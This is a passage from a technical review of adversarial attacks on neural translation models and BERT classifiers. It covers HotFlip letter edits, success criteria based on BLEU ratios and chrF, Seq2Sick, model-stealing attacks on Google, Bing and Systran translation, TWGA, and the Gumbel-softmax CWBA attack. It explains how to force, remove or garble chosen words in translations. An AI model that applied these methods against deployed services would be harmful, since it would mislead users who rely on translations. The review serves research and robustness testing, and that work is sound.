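| Swap | 4.87 | 5.20 | 4.94 | **4.74** | 6.05 | **5.82** |

Random edits do nearly as much damage as gradient-guided ones. Random swaps even do slightly more in German and Czech, though the differences are only about 0.2 BLEU points and may be due to chance. Guided flips have a clear advantage in German, but random flips still cause roughly 90% of the BLEU drop that guided flips do. A typo in every word already destroys the translation, so choosing the typos better adds little damage.

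Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the gap between guided and random flips to the number of choices. With an alphabet of 70, a six-letter word has 414 possible flips but only five swaps and six deletions, so choosing well matters more for flips. This doesn't explain why random insertions did almost as much damage as guided ones in French and German, since insertions offer at least as many choices as flips.

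The paper concludes that untargeted attacks are a poor way to compare attackers on a system as brittle as a neural translator, and it recommends attacks with a specific goal. This fits the results, but the experiment made the comparison especially hard by editing every word. The gradient might have shown a larger advantage with two or three edits per sentence.

Attacks on these translators could succeed without editing every word. In another experiment in Ebrahimi's dissertation, the attacker had to lower a translation's BLEU score by a set amount, using a beam of five and changing at most 10% of the characters. For a drop of one point, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time and altered fewer than 3% of the characters on average. Of the successful attacks, 60% needed only one edit. Random changes also did well, although they had fooled the news classifier only 2.7% of the time. Ebrahimi's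 explanation is that a translation is a complex output with many parts that can go wrong, while a classifier gives a single answer.

A drop of one BLEU point is small, but some of the resulting errors were serious. Flipping one letter changed "Millionen" to "Millioden", and in the translation a compensation scheme of 350 million became one of 350 billion. Inserting one letter changed "Russland" to "RusslaFnd", and the translation changed from "Local media blamed Russia for the incident" to "Local media were responsible for the incident". The attacker had not chosen either error, because an untargeted attack produces a dangerous mistranslation only by chance.

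Newer translation models are still vulnerable to untargeted attacks. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite texts fluently, and the rewrites lowered average translation quality from 0.63 to 0.48 on COMET, an automatic quality score.

### A test for damage to the rest of the sentence

An attack that removes "not" by turning the whole translation into gibberish has achieved little, because the reader will notice. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore measure how much of the original output survives. They start from the model's own translation of the clean sentence, T, and build an ideal attacked version, T_p, which differs from T only at the chosen word. For a controlled attack, T_p has the placeholder for an unknown word there, and for a targeted attack it has the new word. If T_adv is the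 translation that the attack actually produces, the attack succeeds when

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

The threshold α is usually between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the attack must preserve more of the sentence. The denominator is needed because even a perfect attack lowers BLEU by changing one word.

As an example of the test, one targeted attack was meant to replace "competition" with "throwaway" in the clean translation "A war is no longer a competition between states, like it used to be". The attacked translation ended with "a throwaway planet between states, as it used to be". BLEU takes the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in a translation that also occur in the reference, then takes the fourth root of their product. A further penalty applies only to translations shorter than the reference. In the table, the comma and the full stop count as words.

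| Output | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | BLEU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal attack: only "competition" changes | 15/16 | 13/15 | 11/14 | 9/13 | 81.5 | 1.00 |
| The real attack | 14/17 | 11/16 | 8/15 | 5/14 | 57.3 | 0.70 |
| "competition" stays, "like" becomes "as" | 15/16 | 13/15 | 11/14 | 9/13 | 81.5 | 1.00 |
| No change at all | 16/16 | 15/15 | 14/14 | 13/13 | 100 | 1.23 |

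The real attack's ratio of 0.70 matches the figure Ebrahimi and colleagues report. The attack passes at a threshold of 0.6 but fails at 0.8, because "planet" and "as" are new in addition to "throwaway".

The last two rows show a flaw in the formula. If an attack has no effect, T_adv equals T and the ratio is above 1 whichever word the attacker chose, so the formula would count a complete failure as a success at every threshold up to 1. It would also give a perfect 1.00 to an output that keeps "competition" and changes an unrelated word. Both errors occur because BLEU measures how much of the sentence survives, including the word that should have disappeared.

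The ratio is the same whether "competition" is replaced by "throwaway", "banana" or the unknown-word placeholder, since none of these matches the original. A tester therefore has to check separately that the chosen word is gone and, in a targeted attack, that the new word is present.

The published definition of success doesn't include either check. Ebrahimi and colleagues must have recorded removals somehow, because they report average edit counts only for attacks that removed the word. It is less clear whether their success rates also required removal. If not, those rates would include some attacks that left the chosen word in place. The later paper *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) explicitly counts an attack as successful only if no reference translation of the targeted source word remains in the output.

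Another limitation of the ratio is that it compares the attacked output with the model's own translation rather than a human one. If an edit happens to correct a mistake elsewhere in the sentence, the correction counts as damage.

### Removing a word

For the controlled attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues used greedy search and allowed edits to at most 20% of the characters. The black-box attacker picked one of the four edit types at random and applied it at random. The gradient attack had a clearly higher success rate in all three languages, and it needed far fewer edits and queries.

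| Source language | Edits, gradient | Edits, random | Queries, gradient | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The edit counts are averages over only the attacks that removed the word, including those that damaged the rest of the translation. They probably understate the gradient's advantage, because the random attacker presumably succeeded mostly on easier sentences. Its average therefore excludes many of the sentences where it would have needed the most edits.

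The query counts are probably totals for each test set. If so, they are surprisingly low, given that they include failed attacks. For Czech, 1,200 queries over 1,100 sentences is about 1.1 per sentence, fewer than the 1.5 edits in an average successful attack. Perhaps the experiment left some sentences out.

Backward passes and sorting cancel out most of the time saved. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the French attack uses as much computation as 6,900 forward passes, compared with 8,900 for random edits. Sorting would reduce the remaining difference.

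Making fewer edits matters more than saving time. Two altered letters can look like typos, but seven or eight in a sentence are hard to miss, and each one may damage another word of the translation.

As in the news experiment, the random attacker is a weak baseline. A better black-box attacker could find the input word that produces the chosen output word by blanking out each input word in turn, which would take only 15 queries for a 15-word sentence.

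One controlled attack removed a person's name from a translation. The German sentence was about a woman called Auguste who was taken to a medical institution in Frankfurt in 1901, and the model translated her name as "Augustine". Inserting two letters to make the name "Afuiguste" changed "Augustine" to "Rutgers" and left the rest of the translation unchanged. Ebrahimi's dissertation also shows the same edited sentence with different outputs, "Aususte" before the edit and "oyster" after it. These probably came from another trained copy of the model, in which case the edit removed the name from both copies' translations.

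Another attack used two edits to change "verdammt" to "öberdammt", which removed all three occurrences of the swear word "damn" from the translation. The BLEU ratio was only 0.52, because much of the rest of the sentence changed too. The clean translation had "we're still fighting so much", while the attacked one had "we still fight for so much", which is closer to the German but still lowered the attack's score.

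These attacks do not use a separate model to match source words to output words. Ebrahimi suggests that attention makes one unnecessary. When the decoder writes "Augustine", it gives most weight to "Auguste", so the letters of that name should have the largest slopes, and changing them should have little effect on other words in the translation. The words are not fully separated, however, because the encoder is recurrent and carries information from each source word to its neighbours.

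### Replacing a word

For targeted attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search over edits with a width of five and the same 20% budget. An attacker can try to force every wrong answer from a classifier with only a few categories, but a translation model has a far larger vocabulary, and most of its words are hopeless targets in any given sentence. They therefore chose target words by ranking them by the probability the decoder gave them at the chosen position. An nth-most-likely attack tries to force the word at rank n. The easiest case is n = 2, where the target is the second most likely word.

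Even this was much harder than removing a word. The gradient attack did significantly better than random edits, but it succeeded on no more than about half of the test sentences in any language, even at low thresholds. It forced the hundredth-ranked word (n = 100) less than a tenth as often as the runner-up (n = 2).

A less probable word needs a larger rise in probability to replace the original. Suppose the decoder gives the original word a probability of 0.6, the runner-up 0.3 and the hundredth word 0.0001. To draw level, the runner-up needs its log-probability relative to the original word to rise by log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. The hundredth word needs a rise of log(0.6/0.0001), or 8.7, which is more than 12 times as much. The extra edits create more opportunities to damage other words, which also lowers the BLEU ratio.

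The table gives seven of the German-to-English attacks from the translation paper and the dissertation. The edit distance is for the listed word only.

| German word | After the attack | Output before | Output after | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Sysetm | system | scheme | 2 |
| Lücke | Zrcke | gap | bridge | 2 |
| Feministin | FbeminisMin | feminist | ruin | 2 |
| nervös | nOrjvöss | nervous | nerdy | 3 |
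| seltenes | zwelenems | rare | common | 4 |
| Psychotherapeut | Psy6hothearpeiut | therapist | psychopath | 4 |
| Wettbewerb | erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt | competition | throwaway | 14 |

The "feminist" attack is the cleanest of the three in the translation paper. The German sentence describes a woman who has become a visible feminist in recent years. Inserting a "b" and flipping a "t" to "M" changed the end of the translation from "a safe feminist" to "a safe ruin". Every other word stayed the same, so the BLEU ratio was 1.00. "Ruin" was the second-most-likely word, even though it has no obvious connection with "Feministin". When a model is confident of its first choice, its second choice may be an almost arbitrary word with a very low probability.

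In the "therapist" attack, the source sentence introduces Dr. Bob Childs, a violin maker and psychotherapist. The attacker changed "Psychotherapeut" with one flip (c to 6), one swap ("ra" to "ar") and one insertion (i). Childs was "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist" in the original translation and "a brick maker and a psychopath" after the edits. Both occurrences of "therapist" disappeared, although the targeted loss refers to only one place in the output. "Wizard" also became "brick", although the attacker had not changed "Geigenbauer", the German word for violin maker.

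A reader can still make out "Psychotherapeut" after these edits, but not "Wettbewerb" in the attack that replaced "competition" with "throwaway". The attacker rewrote the source word almost completely to reach "throwaway", which was the hundredth-most-likely word. The sentence has 81 characters, which allows 16 edits, and changing "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" takes 14 insertions, deletions and replacements. Only two or three letters of "Wettbewerb" remain in their original order. A person who saw the new string alone could not know what it meant, so the edit budget alone does not guarantee that the source keeps its meaning. This attack shows more about how the model handles a meaningless string than about how it handles misspellings.

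The second-most-likely attacks also differ in how much harm they could do. "Scheme" is nearly a synonym for "system", and the edit that caused that substitution is an ordinary typing error. Replacing "rare" with "common" reverses a statement about how often autism occurred in the 20th century. Both count equally in the success rate, which measures how easily an attacker can change the model's choice of word, not how often the change would mislead anyone.

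The translation models made mistakes even before any attack. They turned a violin maker into a "wizard maker", a visible feminist into a "safe" one and the year 1901 into 1931. Models that make such errors on clean text may be easier to push towards a strange word than better models are, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on stronger systems.

Later attacks worked on stronger systems, although they changed whole tokens instead of letters. Wallace and colleagues used the same kind of targeted loss, with the new token at the position of the old one. By altering a single input token, they made Google's translator output "22°C" instead of "102°F", which would change a fever to room temperature. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, inserted a chosen keyword into the translations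 of more than 75% of sentences. Their success rate is not directly comparable with the 2018 rates, because they needed the keyword to appear in the translation, while Ebrahimi and colleagues had to replace one particular word and preserve the rest.

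## What counts as a successful attack on a translator

The 2018 attack that changed "competition" to "throwaway" in the translation also made the German source word, "Wettbewerb", unreadable. The BLEU-ratio test compares only the two outputs, so it can't distinguish a translator's error from damage to the source. In 2019, Michel and colleagues proposed that a successful edit should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output.

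### A score for both sides

They turn the criterion into a sum of two numbers:

success = s + d

Here s is the similarity between the original and the edited source, from 0 to 1, and d is the share of its quality that the translation loses:

d = (clean score − attacked score) / clean score

Both scores measure how close a translation is to a human reference. If the attacked score is no lower than the clean one, d is zero. The attack succeeds when the source similarity plus d is above 1, which means the output has lost a larger share of its meaning than the source has. Suppose a few swapped letters leave the source with a similarity of 0.85, while the translation's score falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The score has dropped by a fifth, so d is 0.20. The sum is 0.85 + 0.20 = 1.05, and the attack succeeds.

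The rule excludes two ways of cheating, because neither scores above 1. An attacker who changes nothing gets 1 + 0, and one who replaces the source with an unrelated sentence gets at most 0 + 1.

The sum is reliable only if the measure of similarity is. Michel and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, both well formed), and checked which automatic score best matched the ratings. Besides BLEU, they tried METEOR, which also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches, and chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. The table gives each score's correlation with the human ratings.

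| Sentences compared | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources, before and after all types of edit | 0.415 | 0.440 | **0.586** |
| English translations and references | 0.357 | 0.478 | **0.497** |
| French sources, swapped letters only | 0.274 | 0.319 | **0.383** |

ChrF did best in every row, though its lead over METEOR in English was not significant. BLEU treats "dierctement" and "directement" as completely different words, while chrF gives credit for the letters they share. But even chrF scores agree only weakly with human judgments in the last row, which covers the edits that matter most for character attacks.

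### Swapped letters against replaced words

Michel and colleagues used chrF to compare three attacks that each changed three words per sentence. The first could use any replacement word. The second was limited to the ten words with embeddings closest to the original word's. The third misspelled the word, normally by swapping two neighbouring letters inside it, and the result could not be a word in the vocabulary. The gradient helped choose which words to misspell, but the swap was random.

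They tested four translation models from each of three languages into English. Swapped letters scored above 1 on average in all twelve cases, with sums from 1.03 to 1.10. Free replacement did so only once, at 1.005, and replacement with close neighbours never did. These are the German results for the weakest and the most modern of the designs:

| Model and attack | Source similarity | Loss in the output | Sum |
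|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based LSTM, any word | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Word-based LSTM, close neighbour | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Word-based LSTM, swapped letters | 0.84 | 0.25 | **1.09** |
| Subword Transformer, any word | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Subword Transformer, close neighbour | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Subword Transformer, swapped letters | 0.87 | 0.18 | **1.05** |

Free replacement usually damaged the output most, but it also damaged the source. The advantage of swapped letters is plausible, since people read such misspellings easily. However, that advantage depends partly on the measure. Measured by METEOR, close neighbours preserved the Czech and German sources better than swaps did.

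The score can also be wrong about a single sentence. One attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which any French reader can understand. The output changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month. Yet the formula rates this attack as a bad failure. The source similarity was only 0.54 because the sentence is short, and the measured loss in the output was zero because the broken output happened to share "This is" with the reference, "This is from July, 1969".

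### The 2018 examples under the criterion

The "Wettbewerb" example shows the opposite error. Only one word of the sentence changed, so the edited German has a chrF similarity of about 0.81 to the original. Ebrahimi and colleagues print no human reference, but if the clean translation is used instead, the output loses about 0.36. The sum is 1.17, so the attack counts as a clear success even though it made the source word unreadable.

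Human ratings would probably give a different answer. The German sentence and its translation after the attack both fit a rating of 2, which means that some key information is different. Dividing by five gives each a similarity of 0.4, so the translation's loss is 0.6. The source similarity and the loss add up to exactly 1, so the attack fails, because the translator lost no more than the attacker removed.

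In another example from the same work, a reader can still recognise "Feministin" in "FbeminisMin", and the translation, "ruin", is seriously wrong, so the attack meets the criterion. "Sysetm" is even easier to read, but its translation, "scheme", is nearly right, so little meaning is lost. When an attack changes a single word, testers should ask readers about that word, because a score for the whole sentence mostly measures the unchanged words.

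For attacks that force a keyword into the output, Michel and colleagues suggested that the target score depend on whether the keyword appears there, and the source score on whether the attacker has kept the keyword's translation out of the source. The best-known attacks of this kind did not use both checks.

### Forcing keywords with whole tokens

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked a word-based English-to-German translator by replacing whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues had aimed at a fixed place in the output, but this attack accepts the keyword anywhere. At each place, it measures how far the keyword's raw score is behind the best other word, and it works on the place where the gap is smallest:

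loss = min over t of max(−ε, best other score at t − keyword's score at t)

If the gaps at three places are 4.0, 1.5 and 6.2, the loss is 1.5 and the attacker tries to close the second gap. Once the keyword leads by the margin ε, a larger lead doesn't reduce the loss further. With several keywords, the attack skips any place that one of them already occupies, so that the others aren't pushed toward the same place.

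The attacker also minimises two penalties. One adds up the lengths of the changes to the word embeddings, which pushes most of those changes to exactly zero, so few words change. The other keeps the altered embeddings close to those of real words. After each gradient step, the attack maps the altered embeddings to the nearest real words.

On 500 image captions, the attack forced one keyword into every translation by changing an average of 1.8 words. It succeeded 91.0% of the time with two keywords, changing 4.0 words on average, and 69.6% of the time with three, changing 5.3. The captions averaged 11.5 words, so the three-keyword attack changed almost half of a typical caption. The success rate for one keyword was 17% lower against a Transformer that read subword tokens.

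In one of the printed examples, the attack changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air" to get "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into the German. This is a serious problem, because a translator that writes "Hund" for "dog" has made no mistake. Cheng and colleagues checked whether their attacks preserved meaning, but only with a sentiment classifier and only on news sentences from their summarisation tests. A sentiment classifier might well miss a change from swim trunks to a dog.

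Sadrizadeh and colleagues also replaced tokens, and avoided character edits because typos are easy to detect. Their attack minimises the keyword's ordinary loss at the output position where the keyword is closest to being the top prediction, plus a penalty for replacing tokens with dissimilar ones. It measures similarity using a language model's embeddings, because they reflect meaning better than the translator's own.

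An attack that followed the 2018 ones forced the word for "war" into 99.3% of French translations and 83.8% of German ones, compared with 86.7% and 27.4% for Seq2Sick on the same models. In French, it succeeded 85.5% of the time when the keyword was the hundredth most likely word at the chosen place, and 76.1% of the time when it was the second most likely. In the 2018 attacks, the hundredth word was more than ten times harder to force than the second. The later attack could choose the easiest place in the sentence, and it changed the source more for the less likely words.

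The 99.3% figure is hard to interpret because the method allows the attacker to write "war" in the English source to get "guerre" in the French. The example that Sadrizadeh and colleagues print avoids this problem. Changing "bureaucracy" to a misspelled "workforce" made the translator render "rescue package" with "programme" instead of "plan", which is a real but harmless side effect of editing a different word.

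### Copies of commercial translators

These attacks need the translator's weights. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues got around this for three commercial services, Google, Bing and Systran. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences, trained a model on each service's German translations, and attacked these copies with gradients. Each copy came within 0.6 BLEU of its original on news text. The team estimated that the translations needed to train such a copy could cost as little as $10.

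In the targeted test, an attack succeeded if it made the translator replace a chosen output word with its antonym. The test used 200 sentences, and the successful attacks were then submitted to the real translation services. The last column gives the success rate multiplied by the transfer rate.

| Service | Success on the copy | Tokens changed | Successes that also worked on the real service | Share of all sentences |
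|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23% | 18% |

Attacks made on the copy of Google's system transferred to Google about twice as often as attacks made on a model trained on ordinary public data. Wallace and colleagues also barred the attacker from putting the antonym or its synonyms into the source, which rules out the "dog" trick.

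Another of their attacks met Michel and colleagues' criterion more clearly. They found a string of odd words that, when added to a text, made Bing leave out both the string and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 tests. English readers could still read the omitted sentence in the original, so the failure was entirely a translation error.

All of this describes the services as they were in April 2020. Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the three companies, and the figures are weak evidence about today's systems.

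### The case that success rates were overestimated

*Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, by Junjie Wu and three colleagues, gives the most direct criticism of this work. Testers usually compared the translation of the edited sentence with the reference translation of the original, which makes sense only if the edit preserved the original's meaning. But an attacker can make the Chinese word for "sleep" appear in the output by adding "sleeping" to the English, or make the word for "work" disappear by deleting "working". The tester counts both attacks as successful even though the translator correctly translated the edited sentences.

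Junjie Wu and colleagues measured how often this happened on 1,418 English news sentences that a Transformer translated into Chinese. They used a bilingual dictionary to check each success, and counted it as invalid if the attacker had inserted a translation of the word to be added or removed every translation of the word to be deleted. The last column below gives the remaining successes.

| Attack | Aim | Apparent success | Invalid share of successes | Valid success |
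|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | Add a word | 59.2% | 44.2% | 33% |
| Wallace and colleagues' flips | Remove a word | 45.6% | 67.7% | 15% |
| TextFooler, adapted to use gradients | Remove a word | 84.6% | 60.8% | 33% |
| Random replacement of 30% of tokens | Remove a word | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19% |

In the last row, random replacement seemed to work on more than half of the sentences, largely because it often deleted the source word.

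In the corrected test, the attacker may change any word in the source except one chosen word, and succeeds only if none of that word's dictionary translations appears in the output. The edited sentence should also be fluent and meaningful. The test needs no reference translations, so it can use any English text.

TWGA, the attack they designed for this test, learns a probability for each possible token at each position, lowers the scores of all the correct translations, and uses two language models to keep the sentence fluent.

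| Attack under the corrected test | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| TextFooler, adapted | 45.1% | 32.8% |
| Wallace and colleagues' flips | 33.9% | 34.5% |
| Seq2Sick, reversed to remove a word | 57.7% | 47.2% |
| TWGA | **82.8%** | **72.9%** |

On a larger set of 53,834 cases taken from web text, TWGA succeeded 57.9% of the time against the Transformer, and Seq2Sick succeeded 42.4%. The earlier results were therefore inflated, but an attacker could still make the translation of a chosen word disappear in most cases without changing that word.

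Even the corrected figures may be too high, because a translator can render a word correctly with a pronoun or a paraphrase that isn't in the dictionary. Some edited sentences are also only half coherent, and a translator that drops a word from one of them has not necessarily failed. In a sample of 100 sentences, human raters called only 34% of TWGA's edited sentences fully meaningful and 60% mediocre.

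### Whether the criticism reaches the character attacks

Junjie Wu and colleagues list the 2018 character attacks among those that remove a word from the output, but did not test them. Under their corrected rules, all the printed examples would be invalid, because the attacker edited the word whose translation was supposed to change.

But that rule is too strict for misspellings. It is meant to keep the chosen word's meaning in the source, and a reader can still recognise "Auguste" in "Afuiguste", even though a dictionary check would count the name as deleted. The 2018 attacks also had a partial safeguard. Ebrahimi and colleagues rejected any edit that produced another known word, so an attack could not succeed by simply writing the German for "psychopath" in the source.

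The safeguard fails when an edit produces a non-word that closely resembles another word. One attack changed "Lücke" (gap) to "Zrcke", and the translator output "bridge". "Zrcke" is two edits away from both "Lücke" and "Brücke" (bridge), so a reader who saw it without context would have no more reason to choose "gap" than "bridge". That makes "bridge" a reasonable translation. The "Wettbewerb" example fails more simply, because the edited word is unreadable.

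The criticism therefore applies to some of the 2018 results, and more to the attacks that forced a particular word into the translation than to those that only removed one. Removing a word took fewer than two edits on average, which leaves most words readable, while forcing an unlikely word took far more. Nobody has measured the share of unreadable words in either group. As with the news texts, measuring it would require having readers try to restore the original words.

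### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved away from choosing a particular wrong word, and some of it measures ordinary typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates human typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages and tested 18 open models. In one comparison, a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters scored 35.4 on translation with one typo per ten words and 29.7 with seven. When the typos ignored the keyboard layout, the score fell from 35.5 to 24.2. This is a much gentler decline than that of the character-based models of 2017, which collapsed when every word contained a typo, and it fits the general gain in robustness that Peters and Martins reported. However, Zhao and colleagues placed their typos at random, so their results don't show how much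 damage well-chosen typos could do.

Other researchers still attack commercial services, but without targeting a chosen word. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes a black-box attack on Baidu, Ali and Google Translate that uses Michel and colleagues' relative loss. The translations lost up to 62% of their chrF score, and the reported source similarity was up to 0.88. If both figures came from the same test, their sum would be 1.50, far above the threshold, although the similarity measure is not chrF.

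A third group wants harder test sentences, because the best translators now score almost equally well on the standard ones. Kalikman and colleagues did not try to preserve the original meaning. In one case, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". The original reference translations no longer applied, so they judged each translation against the new sentence, using automatic scores that need no reference. Google's Gemini-3-Flash lost 0.11 on one such score, which runs from 0 to 1, so even a strong model translated these sentences less well. The human evidence, from a weaker translator, is less impressive. Ratings of translation quality fell from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5, but ratings of the source's grammar fell from 4.0 to 2.4.

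In September 2026, Zogaj and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write sentences that are hard to translate well. The model writes several versions of each English sentence, two translators translate each version, and a scoring model estimates the quality of the translations. A version gets a higher reward if its translations are worse and if it stays grammatical, close to the original in meaning and about the same length. Training makes the model more likely to write the versions that get higher rewards than other versions of the same sentence.

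Human raters scored translations of the rewritten sentences at 41.3 out of 100, compared with 56.5 for translations of the originals. The English itself lost only 7.1 points for naturalness and 2.6 for grammar, so the rewrites damaged the translations more than the source sentences. The rated translations were in German, although the training had used only Italian, which suggests that the rewrites exploit fairly general weaknesses. But the translations came from NLLB, a model released in 2022, rather than a leading system.

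The rewrites preserve meaning only loosely. Zogaj and colleagues first rewarded closer similarity, but the model then made only minimal edits, so they used a fixed similarity threshold instead. In one example, a celebrity accused of trying to "flog poshness to the little people" was instead described as "slumming it with the common folk". This doesn't invalidate the test, because the raters compared each translation with the rewritten sentence. But the method finds sentences that are hard to translate, rather than small changes that cause errors in translating an easy sentence.

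Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2018 targeted attack, which edits letters to target a chosen word, on a current translator. Open models such as NLLB and TranslateGemma would allow such a test, since anyone can download their weights. They take subword tokens as input, so an attacker could not reuse the character gradients directly. It remains unknown whether changing two letters can still remove a "not" from a modern translation.

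## Attacking models that read subword tokens

HotFlip scores edits using a gradient for every character, but BERT and most later language models read subword tokens, so they have no character gradients. An attacker who wants to misspell words can instead use the gradients for whole tokens or search without gradients. Researchers have tried both approaches on the same news classifier, and searching without gradients worked better.

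### Why letters have no gradient

A subword model uses a tokenizer to divide text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up an embedding for each piece and computes its output from the embeddings by ordinary arithmetic. The backward pass can compute gradients for the embeddings but not for the characters, because the tokenizer matches strings and has no output for a letter that is 99% "t" and 1% "f".

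Each token has an embedding, so the score (E(b) − E(a)) · h still estimates the effect of replacing one token with another, but a misspelling rarely replaces one token with exactly one other. For example, BERT's tokenizer keeps "boston" whole but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on" (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022, *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*). This split moves every later token two places along, just as inserting a letter moves the later letters. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, which uses gradients to select one-character edits for training, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) show "card" becoming two tokens when it loses its "a". The embeddings of the new pieces can also be far from that of the original word, where the first-order estimate is least reliable.

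A changed letter can therefore harm a subword model in two ways, because the letter is wrong and the word is split into tokens in an unfamiliar way. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested the effect of splitting alone by giving language models correctly spelled school maths problems in which every character was a separate token. Qwen3-32B solved 93.0% of them, compared with 95.6% with normal tokenization. Smaller models lost much more, with Llama 3.1-8B falling from 82.8% to 69.6% and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.9% to 24.0%.

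The pieces the tokenizer produces also matter. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted one "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. The tokenizer had often merged a single "A" with the letters next to it. When they made every character a separate token, the model no longer did worse with one "A" than with two.

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), a small Llama model trained only on the standard division of words into tokens lost accuracy sharply as the number of splits rose, while the same model trained on varied divisions did not.

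Byte-level models avoid subwords, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) points out. An attacker who knows the weights of such a model could use HotFlip's formula to score single-byte changes.

### Replacing the middle of a word

Liu and colleagues call their attack CWBA, for character-level white-box attack. They describe it as the first of its kind against transformers, the type of network used in BERT and most current language models. It changes letters by replacing pieces of words:

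1. Run one forward and one backward pass, and rank the words by the size of the gradient at their embeddings. For a word with several tokens, use the average size.
2. Take the two highest-ranked words and divide each into at least three pieces. The first is the longest vocabulary piece that fits in the first half of the word, and the last is the longest that fits in the second half. The tokenizer divides whatever is left in the middle.
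3. Keep the outer pieces and use gradient descent to find replacements for the middle ones.
4. Run the classifier on the new text. If it still gives the right answer, repeat with more words, up to 15.

For example, the attack divides "dallas" into "da", "ll" and "as", and can replace "ll" with "11" to make "da11as".

The outer pieces are long because the tokenizer splits the finished word again, and a long piece is less likely to merge with a new neighbour. BERT's vocabulary contains 65% of all possible two-letter pieces that can continue a word, but only 8% of the three-letter ones and about 0.3% of the four-letter ones.

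The third step needs a way to apply gradients to a choice between separate pieces. Liu and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which temporarily replaces the choice with a blend. Every piece j in the vocabulary has an adjustable score φ_j, and its weight in the blend is

π_j = exp((φ_j + g_j) / T) / Σ exp((φ_v + g_v) / T), summed over all pieces v

where g is random noise and T is a setting called the temperature. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The table shows them for an invented vocabulary of three pieces.

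| Piece | Score φ | Noise g | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ll | 1 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| rt | 0 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 1, which Liu and colleagues used, the model receives 0.48 E(ll) + 0.36 E(11) + 0.16 E(rt). A small change to any of the three scores changes this blend slightly, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each score and gradient descent can adjust them all. A lower temperature brings the blend closer to a single piece.

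The noise makes the attack explore different pieces. In the standard method, the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so choosing the piece with the highest sum of score and noise is the same as sampling from the softmax probabilities. The formula in Liu and colleagues' paper uses uniform noise, which still adds variety but doesn't sample from those probabilities.

A blend can fool the classifier even if none of the pieces in it would. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate the loss twice, once for the blend and once for the piece with the largest weight, and minimise the sum. They also add two penalties to keep the new word close to the old one. One penalises visual difference, which they measured by drawing every piece in Helvetica and comparing the pictures with an image-recognition network. The other penalises changes in length.

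### How well CWBA worked

Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 AG News items and lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2% with an average of 17.3 character edits. They also tested the attack with parts removed.

| Version of CWBA | Accuracy after the attack | Edits | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.2% | 17.3 | 6.1 |
| Words chosen at random | 54.2% | 26.7 | 13.4 |
| No visual penalty | 2.7% | 25.6 | 5.6 |
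| No length penalty | 3.0% | 26.7 | 5.8 |
| Neither penalty | 2.4% | 37.8 | 4.8 |

Choosing the words by gradient made by far the largest difference to accuracy. The penalties more than halved the number of edits and hardly weakened the attack.

The query counts understate how much computation CWBA needs. Liu and colleagues compare its 6.1 queries with 319 for the black-box attack DeepWordBug. But CWBA takes up to 300 gradient steps each time it tries a new number of words, and the count probably includes only the check at the end of each try. Going from 2 words to 15 allows 14 tries, which is consistent with the 13.4 queries in the row for random words, where the attack often failed. If the count does leave out the gradient steps, 6.1 queries represent up to about 1,800 forward and backward passes.

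Tokenizing the finished text again split 31.2% of the altered words into different pieces from those the attack chose. For example, if the attack chose "bo", "sl" and "on", the tokenizer would split the resulting word into "bos" and "lon". Most of the affected texts still fooled the classifier, and the mismatch made only about 3% of attacks fail.

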